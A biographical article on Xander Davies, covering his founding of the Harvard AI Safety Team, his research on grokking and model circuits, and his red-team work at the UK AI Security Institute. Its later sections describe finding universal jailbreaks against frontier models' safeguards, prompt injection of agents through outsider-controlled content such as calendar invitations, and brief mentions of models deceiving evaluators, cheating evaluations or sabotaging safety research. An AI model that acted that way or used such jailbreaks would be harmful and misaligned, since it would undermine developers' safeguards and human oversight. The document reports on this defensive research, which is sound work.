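# Xander Davies: from the Harvard AI Safety Team to the UK AI Security Institute

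## Founding the Harvard AI Safety Team

Xander Davies is an American computer scientist who works on AI safety, particularly on whether the protections companies build into their AI models hold up under attack. As a Harvard undergraduate, he helped start a student group, the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST), in spring 2022. After Harvard, he joined the founding team of the UK government's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025; AISI throughout), where he built the team that attacks safeguards. He has also been a doctoral student at Oxford since 2024. In May 2026, The New York Times described Davies, then 25, as the leader of AISI's red team in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and reported that he had chosen the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

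A few terms recur throughout Davies's career. AI safety is research and policy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse or the systems' own behaviour. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm, for example to plan a cyberattack. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Safeguards are a developer's technical measures meant to stop people from misusing or attacking its model. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. Red-teaming means attacking a system with permission, to find its weaknesses before others do. Davies described his team's work on forbidden questions to the New York Times reporter: "We try really hard to get the answers out."

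Davies studied computer science at Harvard in the class of 2023. The Harvard Open Data Project, a student group he contributed to as a sophomore, lists both his subject and his class year, and The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, gave the same class year in March 2023. Harvard class years are graduation years, so his graduation date is fairly certain. His exact degree is less certain, because OATML, his research group at Oxford, and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, say only that he studied computer science at Harvard.

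Both biographies also say he "founded" HAIST, and the Crimson gave his title as "Director and Founder". But three months after the group began, Davies wrote that he had "helped start" it, and he thanked Fiona Pollack, Trevor Levin and someone he called only Nikola, saying it would not have happened without them. These accounts mostly agree, since he clearly led the group and did a lot of the organising, but "founded" alone leaves out the part played by at least three other people.

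### The first semester

For a full semester before HAIST began, organisers at Harvard had run reading groups and weekly dinners on existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers) and handed out *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on the subject. Davies credited much of HAIST's early success to this outreach, because it gave him interested people to invite. He and the other organisers emailed each person individually and followed up, and nearly everyone they approached joined.

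The rough test for admission was whether someone was "considering career in alignment", the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. Davies set the bar a little higher on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where he posted as Xander123, describing the group as one for people already planning to go into alignment after graduating. Members' background knowledge varied widely, which he considered a minor problem. He cared that everyone in the room took the subject seriously, and he advised students elsewhere to set a similar bar even if it meant starting with about five people.

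Meetings ran from 5:30 to 7:30 on Mondays, with dinner. Nobody had to read anything in advance. Members read together in silence for about half of the two hours, and often longer, alternating with discussion or a lecture. Davies argued that students who had not prepared could still attend, that planning a meeting took little more than choosing some texts, and that the discussion was better because everyone had done the reading. He also thought it felt good to be in a room full of people reading quietly about the same problem. He usually printed the texts and gave out binders, with mock apologies for the paper.

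The texts were fairly demanding. Members read overviews of alignment research and work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. They also read about "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, and about gridworlds, small artificial environments in which researchers can watch safety failures happen. Davies thought the particular list mattered less than meeting and learning something together. But he added that the format probably would not have worked without leaders and a few core members who already knew the field well enough to choose good readings.

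Davies also messaged most members before most meetings, asked people to tell him if they would miss a week, made slides, booked a nice room and checked that the food was good. By the summer the group had 15 or more active members, and by his account nearly all of them were seriously considering careers in AI safety. Because of the admission test, this is better evidence of whom the organisers picked than of how the meetings affected members.

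### Why a research group

Harvard already had outreach on existential risk and on effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Davies thought a group focused only on AI safety would have a clearer mission and could include people drawn to the subject for reasons other than those effective altruists tend to give.

Davies wanted to present AI safety as one of the most interesting problems as well as one of the most important. HAIST's website and meetings deliberately focused on research, with little general talk about existential risk. One reason was that reading and doing research gives students skills and some standing, which help when they apply for technical jobs. Davies also thought a group that presented itself as doing research would attract more members than one that advertised its outreach, and would be a healthier place to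 spend time than one that only discussed frightening scenarios. He still saw the group as a funnel for producing more safety researchers.

The first semester was a poor test of the pitch, and autumn 2022 was a better one, because most of those first 15 members had come through the older kind of outreach, which included *The Precipice*.

### Growth, and what went wrong

That autumn the organisers tried to recruit students with technical backgrounds by advertising on the mailing lists and course sites of advanced computer science and mathematics classes, and by asking well-connected members to message their friends. Davies wrote most of the copy. The organisers also worked across two universities, since a sister group, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), had started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology the same year.

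Sam Marks organised the main offering, an introductory course he adapted from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum by the researcher Richard Ngo. Over 230 people applied across the two universities, and about 130 enrolled in 13 weekly reading groups. About 60 were still attending around the start of December, when Davies and seven co-authors wrote *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022). The applicants had signed up before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November and public interest in AI surged, which makes their number more impressive. It is hard to tell how much the technical pitch contributed, because the organisers also recruited through friends and served food, and over a dozen people each gave more than ten hours a week.

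Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, recommended a $250,000 grant to rent and refurbish a temporary office for HAIST for one year. The organisers thought the office mattered a lot, partly because MAIA did not have one.

MAIA's programmes lost participants at a much higher rate than Harvard's. The organisers were unsure why, but suggested the lack of an office, a later start in the term, fewer groups of friends taking part together, and possibly a particular dislike of reading groups among MIT students. One reader of the update wondered whether groups of about ten were too big. The organisers published no separate attendance figures for the two campuses, so these guesses are hard to check.

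They were more certain about their second mistake. They had unintentionally given most of their attention to the introductory course, leaving too little for students who already knew the basics. The research programme suffered most. It paired 20 students with mentors but did not start until late October, so most of them did little research that term. One organiser, answering questions under the update, guessed that six to ten projects were under way, that almost none of the students had done research before, and that most of the value lay in training. The organiser had also told students that some of the projects were probably of no use for alignment. Davies had designed the group around research, so the focus on the introductory course was a departure, and the organisers worried that they would keep making the same choice.

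The course also didn't cover recent interpretability work, which many participants liked most, until the seventh and eighth weeks, after a lot of people had already left.

### The risk of making things worse

Davies had raised a more serious objection to his own project in the summer, that HAIST might lead some of the students it taught about powerful AI to build it. He accepted that their research could lead to harmful systems, and that speeding up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) would carry serious risks. He also thought that just making the idea of such AI more prominent at Harvard might have unforeseeable effects.

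Davies planned to aim the group's machine learning training at students who had already completed an introductory course or its equivalent, so that they would first have spent time on the dangers of AI systems that do not share human aims.

This answer rests on the hope that people who have heard the arguments will either act on them or drop out. The organiser who described the research projects said the worry was real, because many of the people the research programme attracted were excited about AI but did not care much about safety. The organiser's remedy, which was close to Davies's, was to start a course with several weeks on safety, giving uninterested students a chance to leave before the technical teaching begins.

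Yet the update also listed the late introduction of technical material as a mistake, and the organisers were already redrafting the course to bring it forward. This conflicted with the aim of filtering students, because interesting technical work early on keeps talented students in the course, including the ones the safety material was supposed to filter out. The same organiser thought most of the course's technical content was harmless in this respect, which may well be true of interpretability papers but is less obvious for practical training in machine learning. The organisers' figures for 2022 cover applications, attendance and projects, but not the jobs people took afterwards, so they don't show whether the filter worked.

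### A regional organisation and a public voice

In early December 2022, Kuhan Jeyapragasan, Trevor Levin, Davies (then in his final year) and a fourth founder named Alexandra announced the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), an organisation to support students in the area who wanted careers in AI safety. They argued that undergraduates and graduate students could quickly start doing valuable work on AI risk, and that the Boston area lacked office space, advanced teaching and research openings for them. CBAI would work with HAIST and MAIA, hire full-time staff, and run a winter bootcamp in machine learning using a curriculum from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory in California.

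When a student was starting a similar group at the University of Southern California, one of Davies's fellow organisers recommended above all a call with Davies, saying he had "consistently made really good judgement calls" in building HAIST and MAIA.

When the Crimson wrote about HAIST in March 2023, the group had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, with roughly 50 other students in its introductory programme. Davies told the newspaper that he had started the group after he began doing machine learning research (he was by then working on papers of his own) and came across arguments that powerful AI might endanger humanity. He called HAIST an attempt to create the intellectual community "that I wish I'd had when I was first getting interested in it".

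In a joint statement, Davies and his deputy director, Max Nadeau, argued that researchers had made AI systems more powerful much faster than they had learned to understand them or make them reliable. They wrote that even the most advanced systems confidently stated falsehoods, turned malicious towards users and produced insecure code. They feared that more capable ones might "learn to deceive and manipulate human evaluators". Almost all these worries concern how AI systems behave of their own accord, and the first semester's reading list had the same focus. Misuse, which became Davies's main focus in government, hardly comes up.

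### The group since

HAIST changed its name soon after Davies's time there. Open Philanthropy's $550,000 grant of late 2023 still went to the "Harvard AI Safety Team", but by March 2024 Harvard Magazine was calling it the AI Safety Student Team (AISST) (*Strategic Planning*, 2024). The group had about 60 members and a new director, Gabriel Wu, but the university had not yet officially recognized it. Wu told the magazine that no Harvard class addressed AI safety in the way the group thought of it. Within two years, the computer scientist Boaz Barak was teaching an AI safety course at Harvard. Chooi, Siwek and Wang wrote about taking it, and Chooi was helping to run AISST at the time.

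The group's research, its weak point in 2022, has also grown. AISST (2024) counted over 24 papers and policy works that its members had released since the start of June that year, although the list includes work by postdocs and doctoral students at other universities, and a few of the papers are about MRI scans. MAIA has grown even larger, and its organisers now claim over 300 active members. CBAI still supports both groups.

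In 2026 AISST was running introductory courses in technical AI safety and in policy from an office in Harvard Square. The technical course lasts eight weeks. According to AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, it has drawn over a hundred applicants in past semesters and accepted about half. Each group meets once a week for two hours, and AISST still provides the meal.

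## Undergraduate research with David Krueger's group and others

Davies also did research while he was running HAIST. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, he mentioned working with David Krueger's lab at the University of Cambridge. Their main work together was a short paper on generalisation, a neural network's ability to do well on examples it did not see in training. The early version of *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2022) went to a safety workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) released the full paper under the same title the following March. Lauro Langosco, also at Cambridge, contributed equally with Davies.

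### Grokking and double descent

Researchers train a network on one set of examples and then test it on a separate set. A network that does well in training but badly on the test set has overfitted. In the extreme case, it has only memorised the training answers.

Grokking is a very late recovery from overfitting. Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small networks learning arithmetic tasks got almost every training example right long before they did better than chance on the test set. With more training, their test accuracy rose to 100%.

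In double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again. Traditional statistics predicts only the first fall and the rise, because a model flexible enough to fit the noise in its data should do worse on new data. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that error fell again in larger models, and Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern over the course of training.

Power and colleagues considered grokking separate from double descent, because generalisation comes so long after the network has fitted its training data. Davies and colleagues argued that the two have the same cause. They used "pattern" loosely for any mechanism a network uses to classify inputs, such as a rule of thumb or a set of memorised answers. They proposed that both occur when patterns that generalise well are learned more slowly than patterns that generalise badly, but training favours the slow ones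 in the end. They also claimed that making a network bigger has much the same effect as training it for longer. If so, grokking should appear as networks grow, just as double descent does.

### The pattern model

In their model, each pattern *i* has some probability of getting a training example right at time *t*, and this probability follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

pᵢ(t) = γᵢ / (1 + e^(−αᵢ(t − bᵢ)))

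Here γᵢ is the highest value the pattern can reach, αᵢ sets how fast it develops, and bᵢ is the time at which it is halfway there. The network gets a training example right if at least one pattern does. Since the model treats the patterns as independent, training accuracy is:

1 − ∏ᵢ(1 − pᵢ(t))

Test accuracy also depends on how well each pattern generalises, which the model expresses as a number gᵢ between 0 and 1. For every possible combination of successful patterns, the model averages their gᵢ values and multiplies the result by the probability of that combination, then adds up these products. If the combination includes a "preferred" pattern, the model uses that pattern's gᵢ instead of the average. This preference represents inductive bias, the tendency of training to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

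An example with invented numbers shows how this produces grokking. Suppose a memorising pattern has p = 0.9 and g = 0.1, so it handles most training examples but few new ones. A slow, preferred pattern has g = 1, and its p rises from 0 to 1. When its p reaches 0.5, training accuracy is 1 − (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95. Test accuracy is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.545, where the second term is the memorising pattern's contribution when the slow one fails.

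| Slow pattern's p | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test accuracy with no preferred pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.545 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Test accuracy rises from almost zero to 100% while training accuracy barely changes. Much of this improvement depends on the preference. Without it, the network reaches only about 60% test accuracy, even though the slow pattern solves every example.

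The full model has a fast heuristic that generalises well, a slightly slower overfitting pattern, and a slow pattern that generalises well. A good heuristic and a middling slow pattern give double descent, while a poor heuristic and a perfect slow pattern give grokking. Changing the maximum values of the heuristic and the slow pattern is enough to turn one curve into the other.

This is fairly weak evidence that the two phenomena are the same, because three patterns with four adjustable numbers each can produce many different curves. The model also assumes that training favors the slow pattern, without explaining why.

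### The experiments

The claim about network size was a better test because no one had yet demonstrated grokking of that kind. Davies and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on division modulo 97 (arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96). They varied the networks' width, trained them for up to 400,000 steps, and found that grokking appeared as width increased. Among networks trained for the full period, training accuracy became nearly perfect at widths where test accuracy was still poor, and test accuracy caught up only in wider networks.

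They also found a real example of a fast heuristic. Early in training, the network learned that zero divided by anything is zero, and it briefly answered 96 test questions correctly. It then began memorising, and its accuracy on the other test questions fell below chance. The original grokking curves have a small bump at this point, which Power and colleagues did not mention. This example is more persuasive than the abstract model because it shows a small double descent inside an ordinary grokking run.

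Still, all of this came from one arithmetic task. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), Huang, Hu and colleagues later saw grokking with model size in modular addition too, but only when the training set was small. They considered the broader equivalence between model size and training time still unverified.

### Why it was supposed to matter for safety

Davies and colleagues argued that developers may need to be sure a model is safe before they make it too capable to control. That is difficult when nobody can reliably predict how a network will behave in unfamiliar situations. With a good theory of generalisation, developers might be able to predict when a network will acquire a particular ability. One of their examples was a system trained to win its operator's short-term approval. Its developers would want to know beforehand whether it would start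 deceiving the operator once it could.

They accepted that the same knowledge could speed up dangerous capabilities, which was close to the worry Davies had raised about HAIST. They tentatively answered that people could probably build human-level AI without understanding deep learning much better, but would probably need a stronger theory to make it safe. Better understanding would therefore help safety somewhat more than capabilities. They called this argument speculative.

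The first part has held up well so far. AI systems have become far more capable since 2023, but *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (Kubo, Uda and Iida, 2026) still found no consensus on what causes double descent when the training data contain errors.

### How the account has held up

Later researchers also used the idea of fast and slow learning. In September 2023, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind called the Davies paper "the most related work" in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They too described a solution that generalises, is slow to learn and eventually prevails, and they explained why it prevails. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Memorising more examples requires larger parameters, while a general rule needs parameters of the same size however many examples there are. Above a critical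 amount of data, the general rule therefore needs smaller parameters than memorising does, so weight decay favours it.

Varma and colleagues, who thanked Davies for discussions, also used their theory to make new predictions. They correctly predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if trained further on a small enough part of the data. They also found networks that generalised late and only partially in at least 6 of 200 runs near the critical amount of data. These results are much stronger support than the 2023 pattern model had on its own. But grokking also happens without weight decay, so they accepted that their explanation was incomplete.

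In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) mathematically analysed a simple model that groks without weight decay. The model has one weakly informative feature and many irrelevant ones. It quickly fits the training data using chance correlations with the irrelevant features, while the informative feature develops slowly along a roughly logistic curve. Davies, Langosco and Krueger had assumed this S-shape, whereas here it follows from the equations of training.

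Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues found a similar split in *Two Speeds of Learning* (May 2026), which does not cite the Davies paper. They separated a network's internal representation of its inputs from the readout, the final layer that turns this representation into an answer. On three kinds of task where networks grok, the readout quickly adapted to the training data while the representation improved slowly. Measured on test data, roughly 5% to 50% of that improvement came before test accuracy began its late rise. This supports the idea of gradual, hidden progress, but here the difference in speed is between two parts of the network rather than between competing patterns.

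The claim that grokking and double descent are the same thing looks less well supported. Chou and colleagues also examined a case of double descent they had produced by mislabelling some of the training data. The representation deteriorated as test accuracy fell, and during the recovery the wrong labels dominated the readout's updates. This doesn't look much like a slow, well-generalising pattern taking over. When they removed the wrong labels, the double descent disappeared.

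Kubo and colleagues raised another problem, this time citing Davies directly. They trained networks on images with 30% of the labels wrong, and the deepest network kept improving on test images even after it had fitted the wrong labels. They argued that differences in learning speed cannot explain this. The pattern model can produce something similar, but only by assuming a preferred pattern. However, *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) reported that the point where a grokking network reaches perfect training accuracy coincides with the start of the second descent, so grokking and double descent may still be connected.

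It is also unclear how often either phenomenon matters in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argued in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that there is little evidence of them in real applications, and that they are mainly useful for testing broader theories. The conditions can be artificial. Chou and colleagues noted that to get grokking on images of handwritten digits, earlier researchers had multiplied the network's starting weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. But *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reported generalisation well after memorisation in a language model with 7 billion parameters, so grokking may not be limited to toy problems.

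### Finding and breaking circuits

Davies's other main subject in 2023 was interpretability, which had also been on HAIST's reading list. He wrote two papers with Max Nadeau, HAIST's deputy director, for a workshop at ICML, another large machine learning conference. In both, they looked for circuits, small groups of components inside a model that together do a particular job.

Davies, Nadeau and Nikhil Prakash of Northeastern University were joint first authors of *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023), a paper on how the language model LLaMA-13B looks up the value of a variable, such as *x*, when it does simple arithmetic. The team used activation patching, which means running a model on one problem while replacing the activity of some components with their activity from another problem.

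They set two requirements, or "desiderata", for the components. If the other problem had a different value of *x*, patching should change the model's answer to match that problem. If only the operation was different, such as minus instead of plus, patching should change nothing, because looking up *x* is the same task in both problems. They then trained a mask, a set of weights between 0 and 1 that determined how much to patch each component. A penalty kept the number of patched components small, and they rounded the weights to 0 or 1 at the end.

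This left ten of the 1,640 components. On new problems, patching them met the requirement about values 84% of the time and the requirement about operations 82% of the time. It worked just as well for multiplication (84% and 91%), which was not part of the training. When the researchers dropped the requirement about operations, they got an almost completely different set of components. Patching these met the requirement about values 93% of the time but the one about operations only 11% of the time, possibly because they handled the finished answer instead of looking up *x*. A single test can therefore lead researchers to the wrong mechanism. However, the evidence is limited to one model and simple arithmetic, and the researchers checked only the first digit of each answer.

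In *Circuit Breaking* (2023), Li, Davies and Nadeau tried to remove a behaviour, toxic language, from GPT-2 Small by cutting connections between the model's components. They represented the model as a network of 11,611 connections and trained a mask to make it worse at predicting toxic forum posts while keeping it good at predicting ordinary web text.

Cutting 12 connections reduced the average toxicity of the model's responses to toxic prompts from about 0.45 to 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the prompts that had produced the most toxic responses, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.57. The model's loss on ordinary text, a measure of its prediction error, rose only from 4.26 to 4.28.

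Fine-tuning the model for the same purpose was much more effective than cutting the 12 connections and nearly eliminated toxicity, with an average score of 0.009. But it made the model much worse at continuing ordinary text that came after something toxic. Loss on that text rose from 4.62 to 7.40, while cutting the connections left it almost unchanged.

Li and colleagues thought their method might be useful when examples of bad behaviour are scarce, and they mentioned that jailbreaks are difficult and expensive to collect. Finding jailbreaks later became a large part of Davies's job at AISI. Both interpretability papers reported early results on models now far behind the frontier. His papers from 2024 on are mostly about misuse and safeguards.

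### Two other papers

Davies was also second of five authors on *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (Bricken, Davies and colleagues, 2023), which borrowed features from a circuit in the brain's cerebellum to help networks learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the weaknesses of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, including its failure to make them resistant to jailbreaks. Davies was listed second of 32 authors on that paper, with an equal contribution to Stephen Casper's.

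## Building the safeguards team at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later told The New York Times that the pace of development had surprised even the executives. That November he announced the institute at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. By May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees from universities, technology companies and British intelligence agencies, and £360 million of government money. Its US counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year.

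AISI studies the most serious risks from advanced AI, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and tests companies' models for them. It has no regulatory power, so it depends on companies agreeing to give it access. By the time it was renamed in February 2025, Davies had been attacking safeguards there for at least several months and probably more than a year.

### His post and its dates

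Davies probably joined the founding team in late 2023 or soon after, though OATML gives no date. His Harvard class graduated in 2023, and in his December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks* he said his team had been doing this work for two years. The list of posts on the AI Security Institute's blog fits that timing. By early February 2024, AISI had taken on 23 researchers since October and had begun testing models before their release, and in May it published results that covered safeguards.

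The group he founded has had several names. OATML calls it the adversarial machine learning team, or Safeguards Analysis. In his talk *Safeguards in 2025+*, dated 8 February 2025, Davies introduced himself as the leader of the "safeguards team". By May 2026 the Times was calling it a red team. An undated MATS profile lists him as both "Safeguards Team Lead" and leader of the Red Teaming group.

OATML's biography describes all this in the past tense, saying Davies "founded and led" the team. That could mean he has stepped down, but the biography also uses AISI's former name, so the wording is probably old. He was certainly still in charge in February 2025. The Times report is the latest dated account of his post, and he most likely still held it in December 2026.

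AISI's recent work is harder to attribute to Davies. In 2026 AISI filed posts under "Red Team" on whether models cheat in evaluations, whether they would sabotage safety research, and how well AI companies monitor their own systems. These topics go well beyond safeguards against misuse, and the blog's list names no authors, so crediting the posts to Davies's group would be a guess. One exception is a February 2026 post on an automated method of finding jailbreaks, which presents a paper he led as part of his doctoral research.

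### How a test works

When AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of those protections, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on what the models should refuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor for dangerous content, and OpenAI switched off some protections so that they could probe others separately. AISI's team included biosecurity specialists as well as people skilled at attacking AI, presumably because someone has to judge whether an answer would really help to make a weapon.

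The team then looks for a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole category of harmful requests. Davies contrasted this with getting a model to say something toxic once, and compared a universal jailbreak to a recipe that consistently produces harmful and accurate information, including for projects that need many exchanges with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a similar reason for focusing on universal jailbreaks. A serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each would face rapidly rising costs and get worse results from the model.

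To show that a jailbreak is universal, the testers try it on a range of forbidden requests, which the developer may supply. They also need to know whether the jailbreak degrades the model's abilities, since a model that can no longer do the task is of little use to a criminal.

The main result is how many hours the experts needed. AISI reports what it found, the developer tries to reproduce and fix it, and the team attacks the new version. They can repeat this several times.

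Davies called time "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones. The figure depends on who is attacking and what they already know. AISI's testers get help that criminals do not, such as live feedback on whether a filter has flagged a message, so an equally skilled outsider would probably need longer. But an outsider may have months to try, and can share a successful jailbreak with people who could not have found it themselves.

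### Keeping defenders ahead

In his February 2025 talk, Davies used "safeguards" to mean only measures against attacks specific to AI, which excluded ordinary security work such as preventing model theft. He said that in 2024 attackers won easily but little was at stake, because most of what they could extract was not very worrying. He expected 2025 to bring more capable systems in higher-stakes settings, much stronger defences and much more sophisticated attackers.

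He already saw signs of the stronger defences in Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for harmful content. In Anthropic's test, the number of successful attackers fell quickly as the levels got harder. But Anthropic had not yet deployed the system, and Davies suggested cost might be the reason.

Open-weight models are a difficulty for this line of work because anyone who downloads one can remove its guardrails, and strong ones were appearing quickly. Davies argued that protecting closed models was still worthwhile because it could give defenders the most capable systems before malicious users got them, and give society some time to "brace for impact". He therefore wanted developers to give defenders access quickly, and to keep the safeguards cheap and unobtrusive enough that every company would adopt them.

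How much time this gives defenders depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In July 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Davies's argument still works with a gap of a few months, but defenders have less time to act than when he gave the talk.

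Davies also thought it would probably be too hard to prevent jailbreaks forever. It seemed more practical to detect each one and fix the weakness quickly, so that malicious users could not keep their access. OpenAI had adopted versions of both ideas by July 2026, although it may well have reached the same conclusions without him. It had a rapid-response team for jailbreaks and a programme that gave verified security workers wider use of its models' cyber abilities.

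His other main goal was to protect people using AI agents for harmless tasks. An agent may read material that an outsider controls, such as a calendar invitation, and then act for the outsider instead of the user. Davies thought research on this problem was less advanced than work on jailbreaks and needed good benchmarks. He expected attacks through a model's training data or through fine-tuning to be even harder to deal with, and he went on to research both at Oxford.

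The work had some continuity with HAIST. Davies said he spent a lot of time talking to colleagues who worked on alignment and on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are not aligned. Most of his work turned out to be related to their problems. For example, people who rely on one AI model to monitor another need to know how the monitor can fail.

### Agreeing on what counts as success

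Four days before the talk, AISI had published *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards*, which proposes core principles for judging whether a developer's protections against misuse work. Davies presented the paper in the talk, arguing that a field improves faster once people can measure their results properly and agree on what success means.

The public evidence on jailbreaking was confusing. Davies said in December that it looked very easy on Twitter and perhaps very hard in some companies' papers, and that academic work was inconclusive.

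In May 2025, AISI followed up the principles with a worked example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Davies co-wrote the example, in which a hypothetical developer estimates how much effort an attacker would need to evade the safeguards, then uses that estimate to work out how much misuse the safeguards would deter. Without a step like this, knowing how many hours an expert needs to evade the safeguards is little help in judging risk, because six hours of work might deter nearly all would-be attackers or hardly any.

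### Progress, in some places

By December 2025 Davies could report the stronger defences he had predicted. For example, his team took about 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. He said he would have been very happy to hear of such a change in advance. But his team had still jailbroken every model it tried.

The protection was also very uneven. On one model, the team needed about 5 hours to get past the safeguards for a narrow set of biological requests, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful content. The latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. Davies thought this unevenness explained much of the confusion about safeguards, because a company can truthfully describe strong protection against biological misuse while people post toxic answers from the same model soon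 after its release.

Davies attributed the improvement to effort and investment by companies, such as separate classifiers and extra training. When he was new to the subject, some people expected that smarter models would understand the situation well enough to refuse. He had not yet seen evidence that this was the main cause of progress.

As support, he showed a graph of data from a public competition that AISI had run with Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI security. It plotted each model's resistance to attack against its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. A summary by FAR.AI, the research organisation that published the talk, gives an R² of 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for just under 10% of the variation in robustness. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.31, so more capable models did tend to be a little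 harder to break.

This is only moderate evidence about causes. Davies called GPQA a flawed measure of capability, and a weak correlation across many companies' models does not show why particular models improved. The contrast between biological and other requests is more convincing, because the same model took about 30 times as long to break on biological requests, where its developer had concentrated its defences.

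The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published later that month, lists Davies among the names at the front, and its main findings on safeguards match his. UK government officials announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement (seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes). They also said that every system tested remained vulnerable and that protection varied between companies. Computer Weekly reported the same in *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

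All of these accounts rely on AISI's own tests, so they are not independent confirmation. The 40-fold figure also starts from a very low baseline, because the earlier model in Davies's example was vulnerable to a public attack that his team already knew about. The ratio might have been much smaller if the team had needed to invent an attack for both models.

In its announcement, the government spoke of "huge strides". Davies accepted that the progress was real but warned against thinking the problem was nearly solved. Each time defenders improved over those two years, his team had come up with more sophisticated attacks, and he expected determined adversaries to do the same.

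### The tests of 2026

The next published results suggest he was right to be cautious. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts as an agent over several steps. The Times reported the same six-hour figure in May and credited the result to Davies and his red team.

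OpenAI then made several changes to its safeguards. AISI could not confirm that the final safeguards worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. Other outside testers had attacked the cyber safeguards, and OpenAI reported that the launch version blocked all the serious jailbreaks verified in those campaigns, but it is not known whether that version would have stopped AISI's team.

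OpenAI prepared more heavily for GPT-5.6, released in July. It used over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, and four private organisations tested the safeguards for more than a month. OpenAI said that before launch it had dealt with everything those organisations found. The new safeguards for the largest version of the model blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, though OpenAI accepted that they could get in the way of legitimate users, the kind of problem Davies had wanted to limit.

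AISI nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for the cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently with no loss of ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI credits the institute as a whole for this work, so it is unclear how much of it Davies did himself.

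These times are no longer than the seven hours of 2025, but safeguards may still have improved. The models differ, and the subjects tested and AISI's access may differ too. AISI's attackers have also had more practice. If attackers and defenders improve at about the same rate, the hours experts need will stay flat even as jailbreaks become too hard for less skilled people.

In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new model, Astra, was the first to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's risk framework. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the largest version of GPT-5.6. This is a large improvement, but it is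 not comparable with AISI's results, because a refusal rate measures how a model handles a chosen set of attacks, while AISI's experts keep looking until they find one that works.

### What a voluntary arrangement can do

The Times reported that many people fear all this is not enough. AISI cannot force a company to do anything, and its researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models. It also keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies. Sunak told the newspaper that AI companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", but under the system he created, they can still decide whether to submit their models for testing.

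Davies told the Times that companies do act on what his team finds. He said they try to fix the problems, report back, and "actually strengthen their system with us". OpenAI's two system cards support this, since the company changed its safeguards in response to AISI's work both times. In December, Davies said his team had found and helped fix attacks on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. In May 2026, AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

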